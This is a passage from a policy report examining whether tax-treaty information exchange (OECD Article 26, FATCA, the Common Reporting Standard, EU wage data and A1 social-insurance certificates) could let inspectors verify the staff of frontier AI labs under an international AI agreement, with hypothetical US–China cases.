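Countries that join the Convention can declare that they may tell people before sending information about them abroad, as China and the United States have done. This could alert members of a hidden project to an inquiry before the verifier received any information about them.

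Under the Convention, a country can also allow foreign tax officials to attend part of a tax examination on its territory, which is close to an on-site inspection. The host country keeps control of the examination. Hong Kong and Macao have declared that they will generally refuse such visits, but mainland China and the United States have made no such declaration.

### Foreseeable relevance and fishing expeditions

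The main test is whether the information is "foreseeably relevant" to collecting or enforcing tax. According to a paper for the United Nations (2005), the OECD replaced "necessary" with this phrase in Article 26 after the 2002 model and the Convention had already used it. The Commentary requires a reasonable possibility, when the request is made, that the information will be relevant. It doesn't matter if the information turns out not to be.

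The test is meant to be generous. The information can concern people who live in neither country, according to the part of the Commentary published by the Hong Kong Legislative Council. But a country may not go on a "fishing expedition", asking for information in the hope that some of it will reveal tax evasion.

In one of the Commentary's examples, a country asks for the names and balances of all its residents who have accounts at a foreign bank. Its only reason to suspect them is that the bank has many foreign customers, so the request counts as fishing. In another example, a foreign firm sells an investment by misleading customers into thinking that it frees them from tax at home. Their home country asks for the names of all its residents who bought the investment. This request is valid because the country has evidence that the buyers probably haven't paid their tax.

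The second example is a group request, which asks about people the requesting country can't name. The OECD added group requests to the Commentary in 2012. The requesting country has to describe the group in detail and explain the law that applies. It must also have a clear factual basis for thinking that members of the group have broken that law, and show how the information would help to check whether they have.

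Group requests have a less certain basis in the Convention, which provides for requests about "particular persons or transactions". The *Explanatory Report* refers to the 2008 model, which predates the OECD's 2012 guidance on group requests. In practice, the Global Forum, the OECD-hosted body that reviews how well countries exchange tax information, has treated group requests as part of its standard since 2016.

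### Reasons to refuse

A country may refuse a request that passes the relevance test. Under the Convention it doesn't have to:

- take steps that conflict with its own law or practice, or with the requesting country's
- supply information that either country couldn't obtain under its own law or practice
- reveal a trade, business or professional secret
- act against public policy
- help with a tax that discriminates against its own nationals
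- answer a country that hasn't tried its own reasonable means first, unless these would be disproportionately difficult

A single researcher's salary is unlikely to be a trade secret. The Commentary warns against reading the term too widely, and ordinary financial records don't usually qualify. A list of a lab's 50 best-paid researchers is more likely to qualify, because a rival could use it to decide whom to poach.

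The public policy exception is a bigger problem for a verifier. The Commentary reserves it for extreme cases, such as a tax investigation motivated by political or racial persecution, but also applies it to state secrets, such as sensitive information held by secret services. A government could argue that it covers the payroll of a military AI project, the kind of project inspectors most want to find.

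### Who may use the answer

Each agreement has a use limitation, a rule on what the receiving country may do with the information. Here are the limits for the three agreements and for the 1984 income tax treaty between the United States and China:

| Agreement | Who may normally see the information | Can it serve other purposes? | Can the recipient pass it on? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 26, since 2012 | Tax authorities, courts handling tax cases, and bodies that oversee them | Yes, if both countries' laws allow it and the supplying country agrees | To a third country only if the treaty expressly allows it |
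| 2002 model agreement | Tax authorities and courts handling tax cases | No separate clause | To any other person, entity, authority or jurisdiction, if the supplying country agrees in writing |
| Multilateral Convention | Tax authorities, courts handling tax cases, and bodies that oversee them | Yes, if the supplying country's law allows it and that country agrees | To another party to the Convention, if the supplying country agrees |
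| 1984 US-China treaty | Tax authorities and courts handling tax cases | No clause | No clause |

The secrecy rules are strict because, according to OECD (2024) guidance, tax offices will help each other only if each is confident that the other will keep its information secret. A country that leaves the Convention must still protect any information obtained under it for as long as it keeps that information, and an AI agreement would need the same rule.

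Article 22(4) of the Convention and, since 2012, Article 26 allow exchanged information to be used for non-tax purposes, and these clauses matter most to a verifier. Both require the supplying country's competent authority to authorise the new use. The Convention also requires that country's law to allow it, while Article 26 requires the laws of both countries to allow it. Under either clause, a country whose law bars its own tax office from sharing wage data with arms inspectors can't authorise a foreign tax office to share it.

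Some countries might already be able to meet these conditions. Suppose Britain gets a researcher's wage record from Germany to check her British tax, and British intelligence later suspects her of working for a secret AI lab. If Germany agreed, exceptions in the two countries' secrecy laws would probably let British intelligence see the record. The IRS couldn't give the same consent, because section 6103 has no comparable exception.

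### How often countries use tax data for other purposes

Few countries have used information exchanged under tax treaties for non-tax purposes. The Global Forum surveyed its members in 2023 for the OECD's *Facilitating the Use of Tax-Treaty-Exchanged Information for Non-Tax Purposes* (2023), which India had requested as president of the G20. Of 146 countries and territories, 34 had ever used information from a treaty partner this way, and 44 of 145 had authorised a partner to do so. About 70% of the requests for permission were between European countries.

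The most common purpose was fighting money laundering and terrorist financing, followed by criminal prosecutions and investigations of fraud and corruption. Some countries also passed anonymous or combined data to other agencies for statistics.

At least 18 of 140 respondents had difficulties. Some asked for permission that the other country's law didn't allow it to give. Others got no reply, or a refusal without a clear reason. Permission sometimes came so late that the delay could affect the investigation, and countries complained about the paperwork.

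The report describes two attempts to make it easier to get permission. EU countries can send each other a list of non-tax uses that their own law allows. A partner can then use the information for any listed purpose without asking each time. In Latin America, 15 countries have backed a declaration that calls for wider use of exchanged tax information, and three of them started a pilot project in November 2022.

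For other countries, the Global Forum's secretariat suggests an agreement between competent authorities that names the permitted purposes and the agencies that may receive the data. Countries could give permission case by case, with a commitment to grant it if the request meets the agreed conditions, or give it in advance and have the recipient report each use afterwards. Each tax office would then make its own agreement with the domestic agencies that sets rules for training and for handling leaks.

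After-the-fact reports might not satisfy two governments that suspect each other of misusing the data, because the supplying country would learn only what the receiving country chose to report.

All the recipients the report proposes, such as customs authorities, prosecutors and anti-corruption agencies, belong to national governments. It doesn't consider an international body.

### What binds the United States and China

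The Convention almost certainly doesn't apply between the United States and China because, although both are parties, no version binds them both. The United States joined the original version. China belongs to neither the OECD nor the Council of Europe, so it could join only the amended version, which took effect for it on 1 February 2016, according to the Council of Europe (2021).

The United States signed the 2010 protocol on the day it opened for signature, and President Obama sent it to the Senate two years later (White House, *Message to the Senate from the President Regarding a Tax Convention*, 2012). American treaties need the approval of two-thirds of the senators voting. In 2016 the Foreign Relations Committee recommended the protocol and seven other tax treaties (Congressional Record, 2016), but the full Senate didn't vote on them that year. The committee's list of *Treaties* dates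 the last action on the protocol to 3 January 2017, when a new Congress began and unfinished treaties went back to the committee.

The Senate has since approved five of the other seven treaties, but not the protocol. Senator Rand Paul of Kentucky delayed tax treaties for years because he thought they made it too easy for foreign governments to get Americans' financial records. An AI agreement that sent American wage data abroad would probably meet the same objection.

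Even if the Senate approved the protocol, China's conditions would still apply. China has opted out of helping other countries with their social security contributions, and it hasn't listed social insurance among its taxes covered by the Convention. It has listed individual income tax, so a partner could ask what a lab paid a worker in order to check her income tax.

For now, the United States and China rely on their 1984 income tax treaty. Article 25, on exchanging information, still uses the older test of whether information is "necessary" to apply the treaty or the two countries' income tax laws. The difference from the newer wording may be small in practice, because the OECD has said that it changed the wording mainly to remove doubts about its meaning. A more serious gap is that the treaty has no clause allowing other uses of the information, so whatever the IRS learns from China about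 a researcher's pay has to stay with people who deal with tax.

The United States could close some gaps through tax information exchange agreements, which Noked, Kim and Avi-Yonah (2026) classify as executive agreements that don't need a two-thirds vote in the Senate. The United States signed one with Hong Kong in 2014. That agreement could help the IRS investigate an American whom a Chinese lab paid through a Hong Kong subsidiary, but it doesn't cover tax records in mainland China.

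### A request about one researcher

In a hypothetical case, the IRS suspects that an AI researcher at an American university also works for a laboratory in Hangzhou. It has an email that mentions a monthly fee from early 2024. It asks the Chinese tax administration how much the laboratory paid her in 2024 and 2025, and gives her name, date of birth and passport number.

This request is strong because the United States taxes its residents on their worldwide income, so the fee affects her American tax. The Chinese tax office should also be able to answer it from the laboratory's monthly returns. The IRS could have asked a similar question about Charles Lieber once it knew about his contract in Wuhan.

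China might still refuse on public policy grounds, especially if the laboratory worked for the military. If China answered, the IRS could claim unpaid tax and prosecutors could use the information in a tax case, but the IRS couldn't give it to the verifier. Inspectors could learn about the job if prosecutors presented the information in open court, but possibly years after she started.

If the researcher is instead a Chinese citizen who has always lived in Hangzhou and owes no American tax, the IRS has no tax reason to ask about her, so its request fails the first test. This would be the usual result, because most researchers live and pay tax in the country where their lab is.

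China may have more grounds for requests than the United States does, because it taxes the worldwide income of people whose permanent home is in China, even while they work abroad. If a researcher from Beijing took a job at a Californian lab for two years and left her family at home, the Chinese tax office might have a legitimate reason to ask the IRS about her pay. Some Chinese researchers in the United States might worry about such requests, whatever their stated purpose.

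### A request for everyone above a pay threshold

In the second hypothetical case, the Hangzhou laboratory has 1,400 employees and pays 200 of them more than 3 million yuan a year. The verifier wants their names, and the IRS agrees to ask for them.

The request has no connection with American tax, because a high salary in Hangzhou is not evidence that anyone has evaded it. It closely resembles the Commentary's bank example, so China could reject it as a fishing expedition. China could also object that the names of the laboratory's most valuable staff are a business secret.

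The IRS could make the request valid by narrowing it. Suppose six of the 200 are American citizens, who must file American tax returns even if they live in China. If the IRS had evidence that the laboratory had told its American employees to leave their pay off these returns, it could ask for all their names under the OECD's rules for group requests. China might answer, although the 1984 treaty predates those rules. The list would still leave out the other 194 people above the threshold.

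The same request would fail in the other direction. If China asked the IRS to name everyone whom an American lab paid more than $400,000, it would need a reason to think that those people owed Chinese tax, but most of them would have no connection with China.

### Whether an international inspectorate could receive the data

An international inspectorate couldn't make either request itself, because only competent authorities can use these agreements and an inspectorate has no taxes to enforce. The remaining possibility is that a tax office gets the information for its own purposes and then passes it on.

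The Convention leaves little room for giving tax information to the inspectorate. It allows a country to pass information to "a third Party", but only states can become parties under its rules for new members. A national agency that verified the AI agreement could receive the information if the supplying country's law allowed it and that country's competent authority agreed. The agency generally couldn't forward the information to the inspectorate, because the OECD expects a non-tax agency to use it only for the authorised purpose and not to disclose it to anyone else.

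The current version of Article 26 raises a similar problem, because its clause on using information for other purposes concerns information "received by a Contracting State", and an inspectorate is not a state.

The 2002 model agreement has the most useful wording. It allows disclosure to any other "person or entity or authority" if the supplying country's competent authority consents in writing, and an international inspectorate is clearly an entity. But the model has no clause on non-tax purposes, so it's uncertain whether the inspectorate could use the information to check an AI agreement. Consent also wouldn't override either country's secrecy laws. Even if these problems were solved, the inspectorate would receive only information that a tax office had a tax reason to request, which would leave out most of a lab's staff.

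## Automatic exchange of bank data: FATCA and the Common Reporting Standard

Under automatic exchange, each country sends its partners records every year on everyone the rules cover, whether or not anyone suspects them. A tax office can therefore learn about people it couldn't have named or described in a request. A verifier who doesn't know the names of a lab's undeclared staff would need a similar system.

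Governments exchange bank data automatically under two regimes. The Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act (FATCA), an American law of 2010, gets banks around the world to report accounts that belong to US citizens and residents. The Common Reporting Standard (CRS), which the OECD published in 2014, covers people who live in one participating country and have an account in another. Newer OECD rules cover income earned through digital platforms.

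### From the bank to the foreign tax office

Suppose a woman in Antwerp has US citizenship because her parents were studying in Boston when she was born, and she keeps $80,000 in a Belgian bank. Her data reaches the IRS in four steps:

1. The bank searches its customer files for signs of a US connection, such as a US birthplace, address or phone number. New customers have to certify their tax status when they open an account.
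2. The bank asks her for a US tax form, or for proof that she isn't American. If she ignores the request, it reports her anyway.
3. By 30 June, the bank sends her details for the previous calendar year to the Belgian finance ministry.
4. By 30 September, the ministry sends the reports from all Belgian banks to the IRS.

The dates come from *Informatienota FATCA*, a government information sheet on Belgium.be. The IRS can compare the bank data it receives under FATCA with the account holder's American tax return. In a few countries, including Japan, banks report to the IRS directly.

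The CRS works in much the same way but is based on where people pay tax rather than on citizenship. A French resident who opens an account in Singapore tells the bank that she pays tax in France. The bank reports her to Singapore's tax office, which sends the record to France by the following September. The legal basis is usually the Multilateral Convention, together with an agreement between competent authorities that sets out which data are exchanged and when.

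Each regime has its own secure system for sending the files. The sending office puts the records into a standard format, signs the file electronically and encrypts it with a key that only the receiving office can unlock, so the people who run the system can't read it. The receiving office then reports any errors to the sender.

### What the records leave out

Under the CRS, a bank reports the customer's name, address, date of birth and tax number, the account number, the balance on 31 December, and any interest, dividends and proceeds from selling investments, according to Mondaq's *CRS 2.0 And CARF Explained*. Belgium sends the IRS nearly the same items.

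Banks do not report wages or the name of an employer under either regime. They report only the account's year-end balance and the income the account itself generated. If a researcher received $30,000 a month from a foreign lab and moved the money elsewhere before the end of the year, the bank would report a balance near zero.

The OECD has since expanded the CRS, but none of the new fields concerns the customer's job. From the 2027 reporting year, Canadian banks will have to report each account's type, whether it is new, whether it is joint and whether the customer has certified their tax status, as Mondaq's *CRA Releases Updated CRS Guidance* explains.

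Bank data could still have helped in Charles Lieber's case. If his Chinese bank had reported him under FATCA, the IRS would have seen a foreign account with about $200,000 in it and could have asked why he had filed no FBAR. The report wouldn't have mentioned the Wuhan university. FATCA reporting would have helped less in Huang's case, because his Chinese employers allegedly paid him through his sister-in-law's account and banks generally report the account holder.

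### What digital platforms report

The OECD's model rules for digital platforms, published in 2020, come closer to a wage report. They apply to platforms such as ride-hailing apps, home-rental sites and marketplaces for freelance work. The platform collects each seller's name, address and tax number, and reports how much the seller earned in each quarter and from how many jobs. If the seller lives in another participating country, the tax office that receives the report sends the record there. EU countries adopted a version of these rules, and platforms filed their first reports in early 2024.

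| | FATCA | Common Reporting Standard | Platform rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Bank | Bank | Platform |
| Who appears in the records | US citizens and residents | Residents of partner countries | Sellers who live in partner countries |
| Money held | Year-end balance | Year-end balance | No |
| Money received | Interest, dividends, sale proceeds | Interest, dividends, sale proceeds | Earnings in each quarter |
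| Who paid for the work | No | No | No |
| Kind of work | No | No | Only a broad category, such as personal services |

The rules leave out the platform's own employees, whose employer already files wage reports. They also leave out the customer. If an AI lab pays a freelance engineer in Warsaw €25,000 a quarter through a marketplace based in Dublin, the Irish tax office tells the Polish one that she earned €25,000 from personal services, but neither office learns that the money came from an AI lab.

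Freelance marketplaces know who the customer is because they handle the payment. If the reporting rules also required the customer's name, a verifier could see which labs hire freelancers, who are missing from the labs' payrolls. That would be a small technical change to a system that many countries already run, but customers would probably object because governments would see everyone they hire this way.

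### Why banks and governments joined

Under FATCA, a foreign bank that refuses to take part loses 30% of the interest, dividends and certain other payments it receives from the United States. A bank with $1 billion in US bonds that pay 4% would lose $12 million a year, even if it had no American customers. Few international banks can do without American markets, so most had to cooperate.

Many foreign banks couldn't legally send customer data to the IRS because of their own countries' privacy laws. Governments solved this by signing more than 100 agreements with the United States. In most of these countries, banks report to their own tax office and avoid FATCA's 30% charge if they follow the local rules.

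The CRS has no such charge. The G20, a group of large economies, asked for a standard in 2013. After the OECD published it, the Global Forum asked its members to start exchanging data by 2017 or 2018. According to the OECD's *Automatic exchange of information ratings*, the only exemption was for developing countries without a financial centre. Reviewers from other countries check whether each member has passed the required laws and whether its banks follow them.

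Countries that refuse automatic exchange also risk being put on the EU's list of non-cooperative tax jurisdictions, because participation is one of the criteria. EU governments first published the list on 5 December 2017, following the Panama Papers leak of offshore company files, according to a budget document from France's Assemblée nationale. EU members can tax payments to a listed country more heavily or stop companies from deducting them.

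The data itself gives poorer countries an incentive to take part. Bloomberg Government's *OECD Sees 43% Jump in Developing Countries’ Tax Info Requests* (2026) reports that in 2024 developing countries sent information on 21 million accounts worth €440 billion and received it on 53 million accounts worth €2.7 trillion.

In 2024, governments worldwide exchanged information on 171 million accounts worth almost €13 trillion, according to the OECD. By late 2025, 116 countries and territories had started exchanging data and another 13 had promised to start by 2028. In 2025, the tax offices of 15 Asian countries and territories received data on 76 million accounts worth €4.1 trillion, according to an OECD release that Regfollower republished.

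The staff of every frontier lab would add few records by comparison. Even the roughly 70,000 people who attend top AI conferences, the widest group that Scher and colleagues could plausibly want to track closely, would increase the number of records by about 0.04%.

### What the United States sends back

The United States has never joined the CRS. Its official reason is that FATCA and the agreements built on it already provide for automatic exchange. The practical reason is that Congress would have to pass a law requiring American banks to collect and report more about their foreign customers.

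Many FATCA agreements promise partner countries some data in return. The IRS sends the names and addresses of people who live in the partner country and have American accounts, with the interest and some other American income they received. It doesn't send account balances, and it generally doesn't identify the people behind a shell company. In the agreements, the US government acknowledged this gap and promised to work towards equal exchange. The Obama administration asked Congress several times for the necessary powers but didn't get them. Bankers' associations in Florida and Texas sued unsuccessfully to stop the existing rule on reporting interest, because they feared that foreign customers would move their deposits elsewhere.

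The data the IRS does send may be hard to use. The French tax office said it had received files from the United States but complained of errors in them, especially in identifying taxpayers, according to an amendment in the Assemblée nationale that called for real reciprocity.

The IRS has had similar trouble with the data it receives. In 2018 the inspector general who oversees it reported that the agency had spent nearly $380 million on FATCA and still wasn't ready to enforce the law. About half of the account reports from foreign banks had no valid American tax number. Many people who have never lived in the United States don't have one. Without one, the IRS has to match people by name and date of birth, which would be a serious problem for Chinese names written in Latin letters.

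The bigger problem for an AI agreement is that FATCA's exchange of data is unequal. European governments accepted this because their banks faced the 30% charge. China is unlikely to send full staff records for its labs in return for partial records for American ones.

### Checks before a country can receive data

Before a country can receive CRS data, experts from other tax offices examine whether its law keeps the data secret, its computer systems are secure and it punishes leaks. A country that fails the review must still send data on its own banks' foreign customers but gets nothing back until it has fixed the problems. A country that receives data must report any later breach, and partners can suspend their exchanges with it.

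A data breach in Bulgaria tested these rules in July 2019, when a hacker copied a large part of the tax agency's database and someone emailed links to the files to journalists. According to a later judgment of the EU's Court of Justice, the breach affected more than 6 million people, in a country of about 7 million. The files apparently included some account data that other countries had sent. The Global Forum alerted its members, and partners stopped sending Bulgaria account data. The agency had to improve its security and satisfy outside experts before normal exchange could resume. Bulgaria's data protection authority fined the agency 5.1 million leva, about €2.6 million.

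The suspension worked as intended, but it came after the leak. Bulgaria was already receiving data when the hacker broke in, so passing the review did not guarantee security. Larger tax offices have also lost data. In 2026, intruders took data on at least 678,000 taxpayers from the French tax agency. Citing that breach, Atlantico (2026), a French opinion site, mocked a ruling by the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, that the risk of a tax data leak was very low.

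A leaked list of AI researchers would be much shorter than the Bulgarian files but more dangerous for each person on it. Foreign intelligence services and rival companies would learn from it whom to approach and how much money might tempt them. The people on it couldn't undo the damage by changing a password or closing an account.

### Legal challenges in Europe

The main European case began with a Belgian who calls himself an "accidental American" because he is a US citizen only by having been born in the United States. In 2020 his bank asked him to fill in a US tax form. He and an association of accidental Americans complained to Belgium's data protection authority (PPC Land, *CJEU takes on FATCA*, 2026). The authority banned transfers of accidental Americans' data in May 2023, but a Brussels appeal court annulled the ban that December because the authority's reasoning was inadequate.

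In April 2025, the authority again found that the transfers broke EU data protection law (*Décision quant au fond 79/2025*, 2025), but this time it didn't ban them immediately. According to Freshfields' *Belgian DPA's new FATCA ruling adds pressure on EU-US data transfers*, it found violations of the rules on proportionality, transparency and sending data outside the EU. The finance ministry had until 24 April 2026 to fix the problems or stop the transfers, according to a question to the French government in the Assemblée nationale. Belgium appealed, and in November 2025 the Brussels court referred 13 questions to the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court. PPC Land estimates that a judgment will come in 2027 or 2028.

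Most of the questions, which the Official Journal of the European Union's *Case C-804/25, Autorité de protection des données* (2026) sets out, would also apply to an AI staff register:

- May a country send data on everyone in a group, without first selecting the people who are likely to be breaking the law?
- Is the agreement lawful if it sets no limit on how long the recipient can keep the data?
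- Does it matter that the other country doesn't send equivalent data back?

On the first of these, the Court of Justice has already taken a fairly strict line. In a 2022 case about Latvia's tax office, it ruled that officials may not collect personal data "in a general and undifferentiated manner", even for tax purposes. FATCA may have a defence, because EU law protects agreements that member states signed before 24 May 2016 if they complied with the law at the time, and Belgium signed its FATCA agreement in 2014. A new AI agreement would have to meet the current rules.

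France has so far continued its transfers. The Conseil d'État upheld them in 2019 and dismissed a second challenge in 2024. In August 2026, after the economy minister refused to suspend the transfers, the association asked the Conseil d'État to do so until the Court of Justice rules, according to The American's *AAA Asks French Court To Suspend FATCA Data Transfers To USA* (2026). The next transfer, with data on more than 40,000 people, was due by 30 September.

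The association's president, Fabien Lehagre, argued that the 2019 ruling relied partly on a guarantee that the Americans could use the data only for tax, and that this guarantee no longer holds. The article doesn't say which change he meant, but the IRS had given ICE more than 47,000 addresses a year earlier. If European judges accept his argument, American immigration policy could limit what the EU lets its members send to the IRS for any purpose, including an AI agreement.

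Other cases may follow. The Dutch government told the Eerste Kamer (2025), the upper house of parliament, that several challenges to FATCA were before a Dutch court. *EU Privacy Board Urged To Confirm Limits On Tax Data Swaps* (Pinner, 2026) reported on 26 October that Lehagre, who leads a group of accidental Americans, had asked the EU's data protection board to confirm that its limits on large, systematic transfers will still apply to tax data, whatever a draft EU law might suggest.

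### Whether hidden money shrank or moved

Before these reforms, owners did not report more than 90% of the world's offshore financial wealth to tax authorities, according to *From Tax Secrecy to Tax Transparency* (2026) by the EU Tax Observatory, a research centre in Paris. Such wealth is equivalent to about 7% of global GDP. In an earlier report, the Observatory estimated that the unreported share had fallen to about a quarter by 2022. That estimate relies on assumptions about how well banks apply the rules, because nobody can observe hidden wealth directly.

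Studies of bank deposits support the same conclusion. IMF economists found that foreigners' deposits in offshore centres fell by about 25% once automatic exchange began, and OECD economists found a fall of about 22%. Elisa Casi and two colleagues found a smaller fall, of a little over 10%, soon after countries put the CRS into law. They also found signs that some of the money had moved to the United States, the one big financial centre outside the CRS.

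Jeanne Bomare and Ségal Le Guern Herry studied purchases of British real estate through offshore companies and estimated that about a quarter of the money that left tax havens because of the CRS went into property, which banks don't report. Governments have responded slowly. In December 2025, 26 countries and territories agreed to exchange data on property owners starting in 2029, according to Mondaq's *OECD To Extend Automatic Exchange Of Information On Overseas Real Estate*. Neither the United States nor China is among them.

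Governments have identified at least €135 billion in extra revenue since 2009 thanks to the transparency standards, according to the OECD's *Global Forum's tax transparency capacity building programme reaches new heights in 2025*. The governments report these amounts themselves, and the total includes revenue from exchange on request, which started years before the CRS.

Automatic exchange therefore seems to have reduced concealment substantially, though the most determined people still have places to hide money. Researchers can't move as easily as deposits because they have families, visas and colleagues. But a lab could open an office in a country outside the agreement and hire there, which would be the closest equivalent to moving an account to Miami.

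### Could the same system carry staff records?

Employers would find reporting easier than banks did, because they already send wage reports to the state, while banks had to search millions of old files for signs of foreign residence. The difficulty is deciding whom to include. A bank can usually tell where a customer lives or was born, but whether someone works on frontier AI is a matter of judgment, and the lab making that judgment might want to hide a team. The agreement could avoid this by requiring reports on everyone who works for a listed company, but the records would then include cooks and lawyers, and the Belgian authority objected to that kind of unselective collection.

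The data format would need new fields for the employer, start and leaving dates, pay and perhaps occupation. Countries have added types of data before, but it takes years. The OECD published the CRS in 2014, and the first exchanges took place in 2017. It adopted rules for crypto-assets in 2023, and exchanges under them start in 2027. Under the property agreement, countries have to share only information that is "readily available", and an AI agreement could save time by doing the same. Most countries would then share names, employers and pay, but not job titles.

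The transmission system would be the easiest part to copy, since it already handles far larger files and prevents its operators from reading them. The CRS's yearly schedule would be too slow, because a researcher who joined a hidden project in January 2026 would not appear in a foreign government's records until September 2027, about 20 months later. Chinese employers already report wages to their tax office every month, and American employers report them to the states every quarter, so a quarterly exchange should be feasible.

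A much more basic difference is that under the CRS, China sends France data on people who live in France but doesn't send anyone data on its own residents. If the Hangzhou laboratory from the previous section had 1,400 employees and all but six lived in China and had no foreign citizenship, an exchange modelled on the CRS or FATCA would reveal at most six of them. To be useful, an AI agreement would have to make each country report on its own residents to foreign governments with no tax reason for doing so, which no automatic exchange of bank data requires.

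One existing exchange covers staff regardless of where they live, but it gives foreign tax offices only a total. Multinational groups with annual revenue of at least about €750 million must report their income, tax and number of employees for each country where they operate. Each group files its report with its home tax office, which shares it with its partners. The total doesn't show who the employees are or how many work on AI, although a sudden jump in a country where a lab had only a sales office would be worth asking about. OECD's *Country‑by‑Country Reporting* (2026), a set of reviews published in October, covers 142 countries and territories. The reviewers check that tax offices keep the reports confidential and use them appropriately, mainly to decide which companies to examine. An AI agreement could adopt a similar rule and let inspectors use staff data only to decide where to look.

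The limits on use would also have to change. The CRS and FATCA restrict the data mainly to tax purposes, whereas inspectors would need staff records only for arms control. Researchers would want a firm guarantee that the records couldn't reach tax or immigration officials. European courts would probably also expect a deadline for inspectors to delete them.

An international inspectorate would need its own legal right to receive the data, and presumably its own security review. Suspending it after a leak would do more harm than suspending Bulgaria did in 2019, when other tax offices kept exchanging data with each other. If the inspectorate were the only recipient, suspending it would stop the checks on every country at once.

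Finally, the agreement would need a sanction. FATCA's 30% charge works because it falls on private banks, which can avoid it by reporting. The nearest equivalent would be to refuse advanced AI chips or cloud computing to companies whose staff records aren't reported. That might persuade a commercial lab in a country that depends on imported chips, but it would have little effect on a secret state project that never expected to buy chips openly.

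The CRS's other tool, the blacklist, has worked mostly on small financial centres. The United States has not joined the standard, yet the EU has never blacklisted it. An AI agreement depends above all on the United States and China, the two countries that would be hardest to blacklist.

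## Wages and social insurance data that states already exchange

Two European systems name employers, which bank reports under the Common Reporting Standard do not. Tax offices in the European Union tell each other every year what employers paid to workers who live in another member state. Social insurance offices certify who employs the people sent to work abroad. Many other countries exchange similar insurance certificates under bilateral agreements, but the United States and China have no such agreement with each other.

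### Wages under the EU tax directive

The tax exchange began in 2015 under the Council of the European Union's *Council Directive 2011/16/EU* (2011). Each country must send the others "all information that is available" about those countries' residents in seven categories of income and property, including employment income, directors' fees, pensions, royalties and real estate. As with bank data, countries send the records without needing a request or a suspicion. The OECD had no equivalent standard for wages when the European Court of Auditors' *Exchanging tax information in the EU* (2021) compared the EU and OECD rules.

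The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 1353/2014* (2014) set the first format for the data. A message about wages gives the tax year and then, for each worker:

- who paid them
- their relationship with each payer
- where they did the work
- how much they earned
- how many days they worked

The days matter because tax treaties often divide the right to tax a salary based on where the person worked. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/2378* (2015) replaced this format in 2016 and kept a separate message type for wages and directors' fees.

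In a hypothetical case, an AI engineer lives in Belgium and commutes to a lab in Eindhoven. The Dutch tax office could tell the Belgian one that the lab paid her €140,000 in 2026 and that she worked there for 210 days. The exchange could also expose a second job. If Charles Lieber had lived in Belgium and taken his extra salary from a Dutch university, and the university had declared it, the Dutch office would have reported it to Belgium every year.

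Like the bank data, however, the records cover only people who live in the receiving country. If the Eindhoven lab had 600 staff and 40 of them commuted from Belgium, the Belgian office would receive records on those 40 but not the other 560.

### What counts as available

Wage information is "available" if it is in the sending country's tax files and the country can retrieve it with its normal procedures. A country doesn't have to collect anything new for its partners, and it has to complete only the fields in the format that it can fill. If Dutch employers didn't report where each person worked, the Belgian office would receive the engineer's pay without her workplace.

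This rule made the exchange cheap to start, because employers already filed the data. The European Commission's *Evaluation of Council Directive 2011/16/EU* (2025) estimates that the whole directive, including bank reporting, costs businesses about €604 million a year, of which banks bear €550 million. The wage exchange puts no separate reporting duty on employers.

The European Court of Auditors also found large differences in how many categories each country sent under the rule. Governments have since set minimums, and for tax years from 2026 each country must send at least five of the seven categories. A country could still leave out wages if its files didn't hold them in a retrievable form. It can also tell its partners that it doesn't want to receive a category.

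An AI agreement would therefore need a short list of compulsory fields, such as the worker's name, identification number, employer and dates of employment.

### How late the data arrive

Countries exchange wage data at least once a year, within six months of the end of the tax year in which the information became available. This can be the year after the wages were earned, which delays the exchange by a year. Ireland's tax office, Revenue, sent data from 2023 tax returns in June 2025, according to its *When and how the information is exchanged*. If a job started in January 2023 and the worker's tax return was the source, the other country learned about it about 29 months later. The bank data exchange would take about 20 months to reveal an account opened in January.

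Some of this delay comes from the schedule, which could change. Tax offices can wait because they usually have several years to correct a tax bill, but an inspector looking for a secret training project needs to act quickly.

### Matching people across borders

By June 2017, EU countries had exchanged data on nearly 16 million taxpayers, covering income and property worth more than €120 billion. Wages and pensions made up about 95% of the value. The average was about €7,500 per taxpayer, which suggests many small pensions and part-year jobs, so an AI researcher's salary would stand out.

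The receiving tax office has to match each record to one of its own taxpayers. A Dutch employer reports the engineer under her Dutch number, but the Belgian tax office files her under a Belgian one. Without the Belgian number, the office has to identify her by name, date of birth and address, any of which may be wrong or out of date. For tax years from 2024, the directive requires countries only to "endeavour" to include the number issued by the country where the person lives.

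The European Commission reports that countries can't match 5% to 15% of the data from four kinds of exchange. The data include bank accounts and companies' reports, so the rate for wages alone could differ. Economists who looked for American inventors in tax files missed 14% of them, but had only names and home towns to go on. Officials have to sort out unmatched records by hand, often by writing to the other country. At those rates, a declaration of 900 people would leave 45 to 135 records to sort out. A verifier could manage this once, but the unmatched names might include a concealed team.

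The Commission is studying a common EU taxpayer number, built on existing national ones, and a tool to check whether a number belongs to the person who gives it. An AI agreement wouldn't need a worldwide number if each country attached its own number and the person's passport number to every record, and the verifier kept a table linking them.

The European Court of Auditors, which audited the years 2014 to 2019, found that the exchanged data were of limited quality and that countries didn't use them widely. The European Commission, looking at 2018 to 2023, judged the wage and bank data generally timely, complete and of good quality. The data probably improved, but the Commission proposed these rules and oversees them, and it acknowledges that countries don't properly monitor or publish what they achieve with the data. It estimates that exchanging data on wages, pensions, bank accounts and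 similar items brings in about €1.2 billion a year in extra tax.

### The A1 certificate

The tax directive excludes compulsory social security contributions, which have their own system. Under EU rules, a person pays into one country's scheme at a time, normally the country where they work. But posted workers, whom an employer sends abroad temporarily, can stay in their home scheme if the employer expects the posting to last no more than 24 months and they aren't replacing a worker whose posting has ended. Countries can agree to longer postings in individual cases.

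A person working abroad proves which country's social insurance applies with an A1 certificate from the home country's insurance office. The certificate gives the start and end dates of that coverage and the worker's name, date of birth, nationality, identification number and addresses. It also names the employer, with its registered address and number, and the business or place where the person will work abroad. It doesn't give the worker's pay or occupation.

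A1 certificates also cover people who regularly work in several countries. Since July 2023, many European countries have let cross-border employees work from home for less than half their working time without changing social security schemes, and these employees need an A1 too. The certificate could therefore show that someone in Salzburg works from home two days a week for a lab in Munich.

European insurance offices issued more than four million A1 certificates in 2022. The Electronic Exchange of Social Security Information connects about 3,400 institutions in 32 countries and has replaced most of the paper forms they used to mail each other. Each type of case has its own standard electronic document with the same fields in every language, so a Polish official can read what a Finnish office has sent. When an office certifies a posting, it can notify its counterpart in the host country through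 the network.

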